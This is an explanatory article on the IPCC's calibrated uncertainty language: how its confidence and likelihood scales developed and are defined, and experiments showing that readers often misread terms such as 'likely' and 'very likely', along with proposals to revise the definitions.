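# The IPCC's calibrated uncertainty language and how readers misread "likely"

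## How the IPCC defines confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses what scientists know about climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it or adapt to it. It dates from 1988, has 195 member governments and works in cycles of about seven years, each ending in a large assessment report. Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Background material*, a briefing for newcomers, that governments nominate authors, who assess the published literature, and that governments then approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways to reduce emissions.

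An IPCC report contains thousands of judgments about how sure scientists are of something. Its authors come from many disciplines and countries, and one may write "likely" where another would write "almost certain". The IPCC therefore uses calibrated language, a fixed set of words for uncertainty with published definitions that authors must follow. Each likelihood term stands for a probability range, so "likely" means a probability of 66 to 100%. Confidence is a judgment, on a five-step scale, of how well supported a finding is, and it has no number attached. The IPCC developed the current definitions over ten years and three documents, and experiments have since found that many readers interpret the terms differently.

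### Three sets of rules, 2000 to 2010

The earliest IPCC reports had no common rules for describing uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a critical study of the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, only Working Group I used uncertainty language in the first report, and Working Group II added statements of confidence in the second. For the third report, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote a guidance paper for all authors. It appeared in July 2000 in Pachauri, Taniguchi and Tanaka's (2000) *Guidance papers on the cross cutting issues of the 3rd assessment report*.

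On Moss and Schneider's numerical confidence scale, "very high confidence" meant a probability of 95% or more, "medium" meant 33 to 67% and "very low" meant 5% or less. They also proposed terms for the state of the evidence, from "speculative" to "well established", and asked for a traceable account, a passage in the chapter explaining how its authors reached a stated confidence or likelihood. One question behind the exercise, according to Working Group II in the IPCC's *Characterizing Uncertainty and "Levels of Confidence" in Climate Assessment*, was how to keep slight disagreements among scientists from being mistaken for disputes about fundamentals. Only Working Group II followed Moss and Schneider's paper closely. Working Group I built a separate likelihood scale for results from statistics and models, and Working Group III used no calibrated language.

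The guidance notes for the fourth report, IPCC (2005), tried to fit all of these habits into one system. The four pages gave authors a grid for evidence and agreement, a confidence scale and a likelihood scale. The notes still defined confidence as the chance of being correct. "Very high confidence" meant at least 9 chances out of 10, "high" about 8, "medium" about 5, "low" about 2 and "very low" less than 1. The likelihood scale already had the seven terms and the cut-offs it has today. Confidence applied to the correctness of a model, an analysis or a statement, and likelihood to a well-defined outcome. But an author who gave some future change an 80% chance could plausibly use either "likely" or "high confidence", and the notes gave little help in choosing.

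The working groups mostly chose among the scales by habit. Working Group I relied on likelihood, Working Group II on confidence, and Working Group III on only the terms for evidence and agreement. The IPCC (2010) conceded in its report on a July 2010 meeting of the working groups' leaders that the line between the scales had not been completely clear and that their inconsistent use had confused readers.

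In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The review committee devoted a chapter of its report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), to uncertainty. It doubted that two numerical scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood, were more useful than one. For example, a person can have very high confidence that a throw of two fair dice is extremely unlikely to give two sixes (the chance is 1 in 36, just under 3%), but stating the confidence adds nothing to the statement of likelihood.

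The committee's more serious complaint was that the Working Group II summary attached high confidence to statements too vague to be proved wrong. An 80% chance of being correct means little for such statements. One, given "very high confidence", was that nearly all European regions would suffer from some future impacts of climate change. Another, given "high confidence", was that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020, and it rested on a small number of unpublished studies.

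The working groups had already decided to revise the rules when the committee published its recommendations at the end of August 2010. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues completed the revision that November as the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). The working groups' leaders explained it point by point in the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (AR4 and AR5 are the fourth and fifth assessment reports). The largest change was to remove the numbers from the confidence scale. The new rules also required every key finding, including those stated as probabilities, to be based on evidence and agreement and to have a traceable account.

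The committee recommended that authors state likelihood in numbers as well as words. The fullest way to do this is the verbal-numerical format, which puts the range beside the word each time, as in "likely (66 to 100%)". The leaders followed this recommendation only in part. Instead of adopting this format, they promised to highlight the definitions more often and encouraged authors to give more precise figures where they had them.

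The 2010 note is still in use. Janzwood observed in *Confident, likely, or both* that the IPCC left it unchanged despite complaints that authors had applied it inconsistently in the fifth report. The sixth report used it too. Skea and colleagues cited it as the guidance on uncertainty in February 2026, when the seventh report was in preparation. The IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of that report's physical-science volume to expert review in August.

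### Evidence, agreement and the five levels of confidence

Whichever scale a chapter team uses, it first rates the evidence for a finding and the level of agreement about it. The team rates evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust" based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the support from theory, observations, models or expert judgment. Mastrandrea and colleagues regard evidence as generally most robust when several independent lines of good quality support the same conclusion. Agreement is how far the evidence and the experts concur, and the team rates it "low", "medium" or "high". It refers to agreement across the scientific community, not just within the chapter team.

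Three terms for each judgment give nine combinations. The combination determines what the team may report:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or a probability if possible; otherwise the two terms | Confidence or a probability if possible; otherwise the two terms | Confidence or a probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or a probability if possible; otherwise the two terms |
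| **Low agreement** | The two terms only | No explicit rule | Confidence or a probability if possible; otherwise the two terms |

For the three cells without a rule, the note's writers advised elsewhere that teams should state a confidence whenever they can.

Confidence combines the two judgments into one of five levels: "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". It generally rises with agreement and the strength of the evidence, but no formula sets the level, and two teams may assign different levels to the same combination. Authors should reserve the two lowest levels for matters of major concern and explain why they report them. In the sixth report's physical-science volume, *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) states "low confidence" in long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones. The historical data are poor, but readers would expect the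 summary to cover the subject.

The note forbids treating these levels as probabilities, and it distinguishes them from "statistical confidence", the percentage attached to a confidence interval. This follows partly from the complaint about Working Group II, since a loosely worded finding has no probability worth stating. A more basic reason is that confidence is meant to record how much support a probability has, which can vary even when the probability is the same. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can be very confident that heads comes up half the time, while someone who has never seen the coin and suspects a trick may also say 50%, with little to support it, for lack of a better guess.

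Mastrandrea and colleagues also worried about how a team reaches its judgments. Groups tend to converge on a view and then grow overconfident in it, and to anchor on figures from earlier reports. One remedy they suggest is for each author to write down their own assessment before the discussion starts.

### The likelihood table

Where the evidence allows a team to put a probability on something, it can use the second scale. A report's translation table lists each likelihood word with its probability range. The full set in the 2010 note is as follows, with an asterisk on three extra terms that Working Group I had introduced on its own account in the fourth report and that authors may now use "when appropriate":

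| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0 to 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

The IPCC's terms for high likelihood overlap, although most people seeing the scale for the first time would probably expect "likely" to end where "very likely" begins. "Likely" extends to 100%, so it includes "very likely", which includes "extremely likely", which includes "virtually certain". An outcome with a probability of 97% is therefore "more likely than not", "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". Authors should choose the most informative wording, so a team that can defend 97% ought to write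 "extremely likely". A reader who sees only "likely" may reasonably suspect that the team could not defend "very likely", but the definition does not rule out a probability of 90% or more.

The ranges overlap in the middle as well. The InterAcademy Council's committee pointed out that a probability of 55% is both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not". The 2010 table still includes both terms, so the overlap remains.

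The note calls the boundaries of the ranges "fuzzy". An outcome with a probability of 65% can still be called "likely", even though the threshold is 66%, but Mastrandrea and colleagues never specify how much leeway an author has. They also write that if an outcome is "likely", all the alternatives to it are "unlikely", which means 0 to 33%. This is slightly off at the threshold, where the alternatives have a combined probability of 34%.

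Author teams may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. For example, a person could use the term for the next toss of a coin only if they knew how the coin tends to land, perhaps from ten thousand earlier tosses. A team without that kind of knowledge must return to the grid and report the state of the evidence and agreement.

Where evidence and understanding are overwhelming, IPCC authors may drop the qualifiers and state a finding as fact. Allan and colleagues do this when they call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The distinction between a statement of fact and "virtually certain" matters to the people who negotiate the text. *Uncertainty* recounts that when governments met to approve the 2021 summary, the German delegation asked why it was only "virtually certain" that land would go on warming more than the ocean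 surface. The authors replied that they could not call the statement a fact because natural variability could mask the warming in the near term.

### Which kind of statement to make: criteria A to F

The grid shows when a team may go beyond describing evidence and agreement. The team then uses a list of six criteria, lettered A to F, to choose the kind of statement that fits what it knows about a quantity. In 2005 the list was a hierarchy, and authors went as far down it as they felt able. Under the 2010 version, they use whichever language gives the reader the most information.

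Criterion A applies when a quantity is ambiguous or depends on processes that scientists understand poorly or cannot measure. The team assigns no confidence level. Instead, it rates the evidence and agreement and explains what governs the outcome. If the quantity could be positive or negative, the team describes the conditions for each. Allan and colleagues, for example, report "limited evidence, with medium agreement" of human influence on the Antarctic Ice Sheet's loss of mass.

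Under criterion B the team knows the direction of a change but has little idea of its size, and under C it knows the size to an order of magnitude. In both cases it assigns confidence if it can, and otherwise reports the evidence and agreement. For B it should also explain how far it can rule out a change in the opposite direction. For C it should list its assumptions and, if the estimate is particularly sensitive to one of them, also evaluate its confidence in that assumption. Allan and colleagues' "medium confidence" that human influence contributed to the fall in oxygen in the upper ocean seems to be a case of B, since the statement gives a direction and a cause but no amount.

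Criterion D is the first to involve probability, and it applies when the team can give a range. The team should attach a likelihood to the range when possible and a confidence level when not, explain what determines the outer bounds, and report the chance of values outside them if appropriate. Criterion E applies when the team can determine the probability of an event or a set of outcomes. An example is the finding that it is "virtually certain" that the upper ocean has warmed since the 1970s. Criterion F applies when the team has a whole probability distribution. The team should then show the curve or give percentiles, and describe the tails as fully as it can. Mastrandrea and colleagues emphasize the tails because an improbable outcome may do great damage, and a planner can't learn about that outcome from a single word such as "likely".

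Under criteria E and F, a team should have "high" or "very high" confidence before it gives a probability, and if it does, it need not state the confidence level. Confidence matters here because a probability depends on the models and data behind it. If a climate model gives an outcome a 95% chance, but the authors doubt that the model includes all the processes that matter, the 95% may not hold for the real climate. A likelihood statement with no confidence level therefore implies that the authors have at least high confidence in its basis. For example, Allan and colleagues give a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C for the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019, with a best estimate of 1.07°C and no confidence level, so readers who know the rule can infer at least high confidence. A team with lower confidence can still give a probability, but it must state the confidence level. Philosophers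 and IPCC authors disagree about how to combine the two scales in such cases.

### A worked example: climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming expected from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide once the climate has settled (Somerville 2025, *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*). The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* put the best estimate at 3°C. The full finding, also quoted in the IPCC's corrections to the first chapter of the 2021 volume, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C (high confidence) and a very likely range of 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence).

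"Likely" here means a probability of at least 66% that the true value lies between 2.5 and 4°C. That leaves up to a 34% chance, about one in three, that it lies outside that range. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90% that it lies between 2 and 5°C, which leaves up to a 10% chance that it doesn't. If the probabilities are exactly 66% and 90%, there is a 24% chance that the value lies between 2 and 2.5°C or between 4 and 5°C.

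Neither "likely" nor "very likely" specifies how the remaining probability is split between values below the range and values above it. Each range extends twice as far above 3°C as below it, which suggests a longer tail on the hot side, but the finding does not imply a 5% chance of more than 5°C. The definitions allow anything from zero to 10%, or slightly more if the category boundaries are treated as approximate.

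The fixed definition of "likely" makes reports comparable over time. The fourth report gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, a span of 2.5 degrees. By 2021 the span was 1.5 degrees. The fourth report also gave no likelihood for values above 4.5°C, whereas the 2021 report set an upper bound of 5°C, with medium confidence.

"Medium" is the only confidence label in the finding that the rules require the authors to print. The first chapter originally gave the very likely range as 2 to 5°C without stating a confidence level, and added that sensitivity was "virtually certain" to exceed 1.5°C. The list of corrections replaces that wording. Under the rule for likelihood statements that give no confidence level, the original wording implied high or very high confidence in both ends of the range, but the authors did not have that much confidence in the upper end.

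## How readers understand the likelihood words

The translation table defines what an IPCC author may mean by "likely", but it takes experiments to find out whether readers understand the word the same way. Psychologists had known for decades that people attach very different numbers to the same probability word. People also tend to assume that everyone else understands the word as they do, so neither writer nor reader notices a misunderstanding. David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten called this the "illusion of communication" in 1985, and Budescu later looked for it among readers of the IPCC.

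### The 2009 experiment

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por recruited 223 volunteers through a campus newsletter at the University of Illinois and paid them $10 each. The volunteers were aged 18 to 71, and about 60% were students. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared in three sentences each, and "more likely than not" in one. For each sentence, they used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

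Four groups read the same sentences with different amounts of help. The control group had no guidance. The translation group could click a button to open the translation table at any time. The other two groups had the verbal-numerical format, with a range printed beside each word. The "wide" group saw the IPCC's own range, and the "narrow" group saw a smaller range within it, five percentage points wide for the two "very" words and ten for the others.

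In the results below, "no range" combines the control and translation groups, and "range printed" combines the wide and narrow groups.

| Term and definition | Median estimate, no range | Median estimate, range printed | Outside definition, no range | Outside definition, range printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (90 to 100%) | 86% | 90% | 67% | 53% |
| Likely (66 to 100%) | 67% | 70% | 46% | 37% |
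| Unlikely (0 to 33%) | 33% | 24% | 49% | 36% |
| Very unlikely (0 to 10%) | 33% | 17% | 73% | 60% |

The overall share of best estimates outside the definitions fell from 53% to 41% when the numbers were in the text. The averages for the four words in the table are higher, at about 59% and 47%, so the overall figures presumably also include "more likely than not", which is harder to get wrong.

A quarter of the subjects took "very likely" to mean a probability below 70%. The IPCC had used the term in its 2007 report for the claim that the late 20th century was the warmest 50-year period in the Northern Hemisphere in 500 years. Budescu and colleagues found it hard to believe that the IPCC meant a probability that low.

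Having the translation table helped subjects only a little. For the four main words, their range from lowest to highest value fell inside the definition 6% of the time in the control group and 13.5% of the time in the translation group. Narrower printed ranges did not improve the best estimates much (55% were inside the definitions in the narrow group, against 53% in the wide group), but they made readers more precise. The typical range for "very likely" was 11 percentage points wide in the narrow group and 23 in the wide group.

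The team assigned the experiment's first 79 subjects only to the control and translation groups, then divided the other 144 among all four groups. If the early subjects differed from the later ones, that difference could explain some of the apparent benefit of printing the range.

### Repeats in other countries and languages

In 2012 Budescu's team found the same pattern in a nationally representative sample of Americans, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). This time the team asked only for a best estimate, which kept the questionnaire short and the sample large. Readings varied with people's ideology and their views on climate change, though they had not done so consistently among the Illinois volunteers. The benefit of printing the range did not depend on those views.

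The largest study followed in 2014. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses, and Fordham University, where Budescu works, puts the number of countries at 24. Participants read eight IPCC sentences. The team assigned them at random either to the IPCC's usual presentation, with the translation table, or to the verbal-numerical format. The consistency rate, the share of estimates inside the defined range, was as follows:

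| Term | With the translation table | With the range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

Printing the numerical range beside each word raised the average share of readers whose best estimate fell within that range from 27% to 40% across the four words. The share roughly doubled for the two extreme words, and readers of different languages gave more similar answers. Still, the share stayed below 50% for every word in both formats. Most people who saw "very likely (greater than 90%)" gave a best estimate below 90%. Some may have reported how probable they themselves thought the claim was, although they were asked what the authors meant.

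Printing the range also helps readers outside climate reports. *Verbal Probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and Wills, used the US intelligence community's probability scale to compare four formats among 924 participants. Readers did better when the numbers appeared beside the word.

In *Lost in translation* (2013), Harris, Corner and colleagues showed 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Jinan, China, seven IPCC terms without any surrounding sentences or a table of their meanings. They asked what number each term would imply if an expert used it to describe a future event. Excluding "about as likely as not", the British answers were on average 32 points from 50%, and the Chinese answers 20. Answers within the IPCC's ranges would average at least 35 points from 50%, a minimum that only the British students came fairly close to. The median Chinese reading of "very likely" was 70%, and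 that of "likely" was 50%, the same as for "about as likely as not". Both medians were unchanged when the team repeated the study with visitors to public parks in the two cities.

Part of the gap came from the translation. The Chinese version of the 2007 report translated "unlikely" as a word that means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues used a better translation in their main comparison, but could not determine how much of the remaining gap came from the other translations and how much from culture.

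### What random error can explain

Budescu and colleagues report that the misinterpretations in 2009 were always regressive, meaning that people took the word to mean a probability closer to 50% than its definition allows. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each of the four ranges extends to either 0% or 100%, so any estimate outside the range must be towards 50% or past it.

The limits of the scale also affect averages. Suppose ten readers all understand "very likely" as 95%, but careless use of the slider moves four answers by 30 points, two up and two down. The two downward slips land on 65%, while the two upward slips stop at 100%, the end of the slider, instead of reaching 125%. The average is then (6 × 95 + 2 × 65 + 2 × 100) / 10 = 90%, five points lower than what every reader understood. Slips that are equally likely to go up or down can lower this average but never raise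 it. An average such as the 41% that Mother Jones gives for the public's reading of "very unlikely" therefore combines misunderstanding of the word with random error in the answers.

Such slips can explain only some of the answers outside the defined range. If readers understand "very likely" as a probability inside that range, only downward slips can take their answers outside it, so slips that are equally likely to go up or down can put at most half of the answers outside. In the 2014 study, 81% of the estimates for "very likely" were outside even with the translation table, as were 84% for "very unlikely" and more than 60% for each of the milder words. The Chinese median of 70% for "very likely" is also hard to explain as noise, because a minority of wild answers barely moves a median. Readers who answer 50% when they mean "no idea" would have to be in the majority to produce these results.

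In the 2009 figures for "likely", fewer than half of the estimates were outside the IPCC's definition, and the median of 67% was just above its lower limit. On that evidence alone, the typical American volunteer read the word correctly.

The low-probability words have a further problem. Budescu and colleagues wanted three sentences for each term, so they altered four of the IPCC's, replacing "likely" with "unlikely" or "very likely" with "very unlikely" and reversing the claim to match. All three "unlikely" sentences were altered. One of the "very unlikely" sentences stated that heat waves and heavy rain were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. A reader who understands "very unlikely" but loses track of one negative there will answer 90% instead of 10%.

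*Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the data. With no guidance, readers' best estimates averaged 81% for "very likely" and 35% for "very unlikely", rather than the 19% that would mirror 81%. Printing the IPCC's range moved the averages only to 83% and 30%. The paper also compared the heat-wave sentence with its positively worded version. Since heat waves either will or will not become more frequent, a reader's best estimates for the two should add up to 100%. The median sum was close to that, but the average was 112%. This would happen if, for example, 85% of readers answered coherently and 15% missed a negative and answered 90% both times.

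According to a Shaping Tomorrow's World blog post about the reanalysis, *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, the medians for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are fairly close to symmetric about 50% when each answer is counted separately. In the 2009 paper they are far from symmetric, at 86% and 33%, probably because the paper averaged each subject's answers to the three sentences before taking the median. A subject who answers 10%, 10% and 80% for "very unlikely" has understood it two times out of three but has an average of 33%. If a quarter of all answers were misreadings like this, independently of one another, 58% of subjects would have at least one (1 − 0.75³), which is enough to move the median subject out of the range.

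Double negatives, which the blog post calls decidedly more confusing than any other combination, probably account for some of these stray answers. They cannot account for all the answers, because two of the three "very unlikely" sentences had no second negative, and the 2009 analysis found no systematic differences among sentences that shared a term. Smithson and colleagues concluded that only a new experiment, pairing positive and negative words with positive and negative events, could separate the causes.

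Newer work suggests that people understand "unlikely" better than the 2009 result indicated. In the eight experiments of *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked British residents about simple forecasts, such as that an area was unlikely to flood. Participants read "unlikely" as 19% on average in one experiment and 24% in another, both within the IPCC's range of 0 to 33%. But the word misled many participants about whether scientists agreed. About half thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for a scientist who spoke of "a small possibility".

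It is well established that readers take "very likely" to mean a probability closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, and that printing the numerical range beside the term reduces this error. The 2014 study assigned people at random to see the terms with or without the ranges, and accidental wrong answers should be equally common in both groups, so they should not account for the difference. The size of the error for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" is much less certain.

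### Spread between readers and reversed order

Readers can be right on average and still disagree widely with each other, so the spread of their answers is a separate problem from a shifted average. The two are easy to confuse in the data because answers bunch up near the ends of the scale, and a group whose average moves towards 50% will usually spread out as well. Smithson and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates the average and the spread separately. Negative wording made readers' answers vary more, even after allowing for the shift in the average, and printing the range made them vary less. In three of the four groups, about a quarter of subjects thought that "very unlikely" could mean a probability above 80%, and at least a quarter thought that "very likely" could mean one below 50%.

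Some of the variation comes from the event described. The 2009 volunteers gave "likely" higher values when it described a human influence on extremely hot and cold nights than when it described how much melting ice had contributed to an ancient rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspected that vagueness was one cause, since readers may differ over what counts as "extreme" as well as over "likely". Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which people read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome was very bad than when it was fairly neutral. This effect of severity differs from regressive reading. For a catastrophe that the IPCC calls "very unlikely", it would push readers' estimates up towards 50%, but for one the IPCC calls "very likely", it would push them away from 50% and so offset part of the regressive error.

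Readers may also put the words in the wrong order. In 2009, 64% of subjects without printed ranges reversed at least one pair of terms, giving the stronger word the lower probability. Of those with the ranges, 50% did. This may be the most damaging error for anyone comparing findings, because a reader who reverses two terms will mistake the better-supported claim for the weaker one. The translation table hardly reduced the number of reversals, which averaged 1.7 per subject with it and 1.8 without it.

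The British and Chinese results seem even worse, partly because Harris and colleagues counted people as correct only if they put all seven terms in the IPCC's strict order. A person who gave two neighbouring terms the same number failed without reversing anything. Only 37% of the British students and 6% of the Chinese students passed, and in the parks the figures were 20% and 9%. Some people did misread a term outright. The researchers overheard one participant in London reasoning that "exceptionally unlikely" deserved a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

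### Whether expertise helps

IPCC authors ought to know the definitions better than volunteers do. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors from the sixth assessment cycle. They asked what probability interval "likely" and "very unlikely" conveyed when paired with "high confidence" or "medium confidence", showing the pairs both alone and in IPCC sentences.

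When the likelihood word was paired with "high confidence", 50% of the authors' intervals for "likely" and 42% of those for "very unlikely" fell inside the definitions. When the 2009 volunteers could open the translation table, 16% and 7.5% of the whole ranges they gave were inside. This is the nearest comparison, and only a rough one because the questions differed, but the authors did much better. Their advantage shrank with "medium confidence", where only 18% and 20% of their intervals were inside. They had widened their intervals and moved them towards 50%, as though lower confidence changed the meaning of the likelihood word, although nothing in the IPCC's table provides for that.

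Familiarity with the rules varied by field. Of the physical scientists, 81% reported following the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 53% of the social scientists and 50% of the engineers, though only 16 physical scientists answered. Social scientists also gave fewer correct intervals than earth scientists. Taking part was voluntary, and authors interested in uncertainty language were probably more inclined to respond, so the results may overstate how well IPCC authors as a whole understand the terms. Even so, among the 111 respondents who named a single discipline, 29% placed none of their eight intervals inside the definitions.

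## Disputes over the definitions and proposals to change them

Most readers interpret "very likely" as a probability outside its defined range, even when they have the translation table in front of them. People who blame the readers will want to explain the table better. Others will blame the table and want to move its boundaries closer to where readers already put them, a change Budescu has argued for since 2015.

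### Ranges taken from ordinary usage

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) used data from the survey behind the 2014 study. After reading the IPCC's sentences, participants had seen each of the four main words on its own and given the lowest, highest and best value they usually associate with it. The team derived new ranges in two ways from the answers of roughly 340 Americans.

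The simpler method uses only the best estimates. The team plotted how many people gave each value for two neighbouring words, such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and put the boundary where the two curves cross. The other method uses all three answers to build a membership function, which gives each probability a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a word. The score is 1 at a person's best estimate and falls in a straight line to 0 at their lowest and highest values. If someone thinks "likely" runs from 50 to 90%, with a best estimate of 70%, a probability of 60% scores 0.5. The team averaged these scores across people and assigned each probability to the word with the highest average.

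| Term | IPCC definition | From best estimates | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90 to 100% | 65 to 100% | 75 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% | 45 to 65% | 40 to 75% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% | 15 to 45% | 15 to 40% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% | 0 to 15% | 0 to 15% |

The team then checked how many of the estimates that British and Australian readers gave for the words in IPCC sentences fell inside each set of ranges. On average, 40% fell inside the ranges based on best estimates, 43% inside those based on membership functions, and about 26% inside the IPCC's own ranges (27% in Britain and 25% in Australia).

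The published figures aren't quite consistent. A table in the paper gives rates of 41 to 50% for the new ranges. In Ho and colleagues' supplement, the 95% confidence interval for the Australian figure of 25% runs from about 29 to 38%, which excludes the figure itself. If the interval is right, the gain in Australia was closer to 10 percentage points than 15.

Width does not explain why the new ranges matched readers' answers better. Random answers spread evenly from 0 to 100% would fall inside the IPCC's four ranges 22% of the time on average, and inside the new ones 25% of the time. The readers also had the IPCC's table available, which should have favoured the IPCC's ranges if it had any effect.

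But the experiment shows only that the new ranges are closer to what people already think the words mean, since nobody in it read a report that used those ranges. At least half of the answers still fell outside them, because people differ too much for any single table to fit them all. The 2014 study also reached a rate of 40% by printing the IPCC's existing ranges beside the words.

A second experiment, with intelligence analysts, gave more mixed results. The team derived ranges for a five-word scale from 34 Canadian analysts, and these ranges contained 78 or 79% of the answers of 27 British analysts. An existing American scale not based on such data contained 81%.

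### The case for each kind of definition

Ho and colleagues object that small committees of experts usually define such words by fiat, without studying the people who will read them. This matters more for "likely" than for an invented term like "category 4", which first-time readers know they have to look up. Readers have used "likely" all their lives, so nothing prompts them to check its definition.

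However, ordinary usage makes a poor technical scale. Both of the new ranges for "likely" extend below 50%, so authors could call an outcome "likely" when it will probably not happen. With the ranges based on best estimates, everything above 65% becomes "very likely". Nearly every finding the IPCC now calls "likely" would then move up a category without any new evidence, and someone comparing the 2021 report with its successor would wrongly conclude that the findings had become more certain. "Very likely" would also cover probabilities of both 70% and 95%, which is a large difference to someone designing a flood defence.

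It's also unclear whose usage the IPCC should follow. The new ranges come from Americans, but the IPCC writes for 195 governments. The Chinese students described earlier typically read "very likely" as 70%, which is inside one of the two new ranges for that term and outside the other. A separate table for each language might suit readers better, but then a finding's meaning could change in translation.

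Printing the ranges seems a better remedy than changing the definitions. It has raised the consistency rate by about as much as new definitions might, researchers have tested it on readers in many languages, and it keeps earlier reports comparable with later ones.

### Budescu's proposals to the IPCC

Budescu asked for both changes in a paper for an IPCC meeting on communication, held in Oslo in February 2016. The IPCC would keep its seven words but move the boundaries to match the public's understanding, and the categories would no longer overlap. Every likelihood word would appear with a range. Authors who were confident enough could print a narrower range than the default. If "likely" meant 60 to 85%, for instance, they might write "likely (65 to 75%)". The 60% lower bound in that example is well above the 40 or 45% at which the survey-based ranges begin. Improbable outcomes would therefore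 not be called "likely", but the definition would depart from the usage that Ho and colleagues measured.

Defenders of verbal terms usually argue that people find words more natural and that an exact number suggests more precision than the evidence supports. This is a good reason not to print "78%" but a weak reason to leave out "66 to 100%", because an author who writes "likely" has already asserted that range.

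Disagreement among authors is a more serious difficulty, though mainly for the other proposals. Three authors who put a probability at 70, 80 and 95% can all accept "likely" as the IPCC now defines it. If "likely" meant 60 to 85%, the third author could not accept it, and if the team printed a range of 65 to 75%, only the first could. A divided team could choose not to print a narrower range, but non-overlapping categories would apply to every team. A team that knew only that a probability was above 66% would have to show that it was also below 85%, or else print a range that covers two categories. The benefit is that readers who take "likely" to exclude "very likely" would be right.

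If likelihood findings carried percentages, findings that have only a confidence level might also be easier to challenge when delegations negotiate the summary. According to *Uncertainty*, Saudi Arabia's delegation repeatedly challenged uncalibrated wording at the 2021 approval session, which slowed the proceedings and raised doubts about statements that were hard to quantify.

### What "likely, medium confidence" tells a decision maker

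New boundaries would not settle what a likelihood means when it comes with a confidence level. Suppose a planner reads that the sea is "unlikely" to rise by more than a metre by some date, with "medium confidence". In the table, "unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 33%. Medium confidence is a reason to trust that range somewhat less, but the planner still does not know whether to allow for a 35% chance or a 60% chance.

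Janzwood found in interviews that IPCC authors themselves read such pairs in two ways. Some treat the scales as interchangeable, so that "very likely" and "very high confidence" express much the same trust in a finding and differ only in whether the evidence is quantitative. On this reading, "likely, medium confidence" rates one thing twice. Most interviewees instead treat the likelihood as the output of a model or statistical analysis, and the confidence as their own judgment about it. The pair then means that an analysis gave a probability of at least 66% and that the authors trust the analysis moderately.

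In 2018 the philosophers Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a more exact meaning. They began with a puzzle in the 2013 report, which made these two statements about climate sensitivity:

- It is likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence).
- It is very unlikely to be greater than 6°C (medium confidence).

If the probability of a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C is at least 66%, the probability of a value above 6°C is at most 34%, which makes such a value "unlikely", apparently with high confidence. Yet the report assigns only medium confidence to its statement about values above 6°C. Either the two statements conflict, or a conclusion can have a different level of confidence from the statement that implies it.

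Helgeson, Bradley and Hill resolve this by attaching confidence to the whole probability statement rather than to the outcome. Report authors can then have medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most 10%, and high confidence that it is at most 33%, because the second range is wider. They can therefore raise their confidence without new research by widening the range, or narrow the range by accepting less confidence.

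To make this precise, they represent each confidence level by a set of probability distributions. Suppose the distributions in the medium-confidence set give a 0, 5 or 10% chance of exceeding 6°C. The high-confidence set contains all of those, plus some that give a 20 or 33% chance. The range at each level runs from the lowest probability in its set to the highest, so it is 0 to 10% at medium confidence and 0 to 33% at high confidence. A group of findings is consistent if a single series of nested sets can produce them all.

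Helgeson, Bradley and Hill opposed a 2017 suggestion by Katharine Mach and colleagues that authors should preferably report the likelihood alone, because the confidence level is useful to planners. On their account, "likely, medium confidence" means that the authors would need a wider range before they had high confidence, and a planner for whom a mistake would be disastrous can ask for that range. Planners can also distinguish between two policies that rest on equally "likely" findings when one finding has much more evidence behind it.

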